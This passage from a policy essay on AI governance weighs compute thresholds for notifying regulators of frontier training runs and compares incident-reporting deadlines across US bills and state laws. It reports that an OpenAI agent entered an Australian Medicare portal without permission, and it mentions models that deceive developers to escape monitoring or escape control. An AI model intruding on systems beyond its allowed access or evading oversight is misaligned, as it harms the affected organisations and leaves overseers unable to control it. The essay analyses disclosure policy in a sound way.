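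Newer models don't always use more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better results by putting extra effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either total, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a notification threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the newer, more capable GPT-5.

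Under New York's approach, a company that has trained one frontier model will probably stay on the register whatever the size of its next model, which a register of individual runs could miss. This advantage is limited because many of the act's other duties apply only to models above the threshold.

Thresholds also become less strict as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials to raise its threshold but not to lower it. Raising it would spare companies whose once-impressive models had become ordinary. If dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, officials would need to ask Congress to lower the threshold.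 The European Commission can raise or lower its own.

The alternative is to define the most dangerous models by what they can do. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would have the Commerce Department decide which models had capabilities that posed significant risks, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A capability test measures danger better, but nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet, so compute is still the most practical trigger for notice before training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination, but say it should not by itself determine what a developer must do about them.

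### Incident reports and the Medicare portal

Even a perfect register of training runs would not record what a model did after training. Clinical trials have a separate system for reporting problems that arise after registration. The sponsor of an American drug trial must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. Incident reports from AI companies serve a similar purpose.

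In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its AI agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but the portal's operators needed to know early because they were the ones who could check which records the agent had reached and close the way in.

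American law gave OpenAI little reason to disclose quickly. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. Neither rule covers an intrusion simply because an AI agent carried it out.

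The newer AI laws and bills set deadlines of their own, but an incident has to meet their definitions first.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the developer | Would an intrusion that injured nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Probably not, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
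| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | Seven days | Perhaps, if the model had tried to evade human oversight |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model |

Whatever day in August OpenAI learned of the intrusion, deadlines of 72 hours or seven days would have expired before 10 September. California's 15-day deadline would have expired too, unless OpenAI learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August. But the state definitions, which IRMI sets out for New York, would probably have excluded the case. They cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

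The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control, which is a clear improvement. But it does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could still switch off. The June draft allowed 15 days but also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which would cover an unwanted intrusion more easily. Congress could combine the June definition with the July deadline.

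These reports would also go to American officials. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says that New York's office may pass them to other government authorities, but Australian officials would have to wait until someone shared them. When an agent enters another organization's computers, the law should require the developer to tell that organization directly, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't have to learn of a break-in from a regulator on another continent.

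A short first report needn't take long to write. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what New York wants in it: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can investigate further after sending it. Tight deadlines will produce some false alarms, but closing a mistaken report is easier than undoing weeks of unnoticed access.

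The public will see little of what developers report. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state will publish an annual summary, and the FRONTIER Act would send Congress anonymized totals. Secrecy makes sense until the developer fixes a security flaw. After that, it mainly keeps other companies from learning about the danger and outsiders from noticing late reports. New York and the FRONTIER Act would both accept reports from the public, so a victim or a security researcher could report an incident that the developer had failed to report.

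### Whether notification is worth requiring

Supporters can point out that notification requires very little work. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run already knows how many chips it will use and when it will start, and it can send those facts to an official in an afternoon. The government then has months to arrange testing and ask about security before the model is finished and worth stealing.

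Notification would also simplify employees' complaints. Under SB 53, someone who reports a danger may have to show that it could be catastrophic. Someone who reports an unregistered run would need to know only that the run was above the threshold and that the company had not declared it. An official could check both facts without deciding how dangerous AI is.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a broader case for disclosure. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, by trusting companies to manage them and giving the government power to check their claims. The report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the report's authors, has since joined Anthropic.

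Critics object that compute is a bad measure of danger and getting worse. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. DeepSeek's R1 supports her argument. The objection is strong against using a threshold to decide which models are safe, but weaker against using one to decide which companies should send a short notice, because an unnecessary notice wastes only an afternoon. A missed notice is more serious, so a government should be able to add models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

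A file on every large training run would need to contain only the start date, expected compute, location and a contact. That would be enough for an official to begin asking questions, and the company could keep its methods to itself. Keeping the file this short would help answer another objection, that it would be a valuable target for spies.

Opponents of regulation also fear that a duty to notify will become a duty to get a licence. Once officials know about a run in advance, they may want the power to approve it, and a slow approval could make a company lose its lead over a foreign rival. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in his overview of American rules that the current administration prefers voluntary safeguards. Congress could address this fear by letting a run proceed as soon as the company had sent its notice, and by keeping any power to stop a run separate and subject to appeal. The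 FRONTIER Act already keeps its emergency orders separate and open to appeal.

The hardest objection to answer is that notification mostly covers companies that are already visible and willing to comply. A developer who wanted to hide a run would not send a notice, just as He Jiankui did not register his trial until the twins had been born. Requiring cloud providers to report their largest customers would help detect a newcomer's run. For established companies, the government could publish each notice, with its date, a year after receiving it. Competitors would learn little from a year-old entry, and outsiders could check whether the company had notified the government before training or only once the model was ready.
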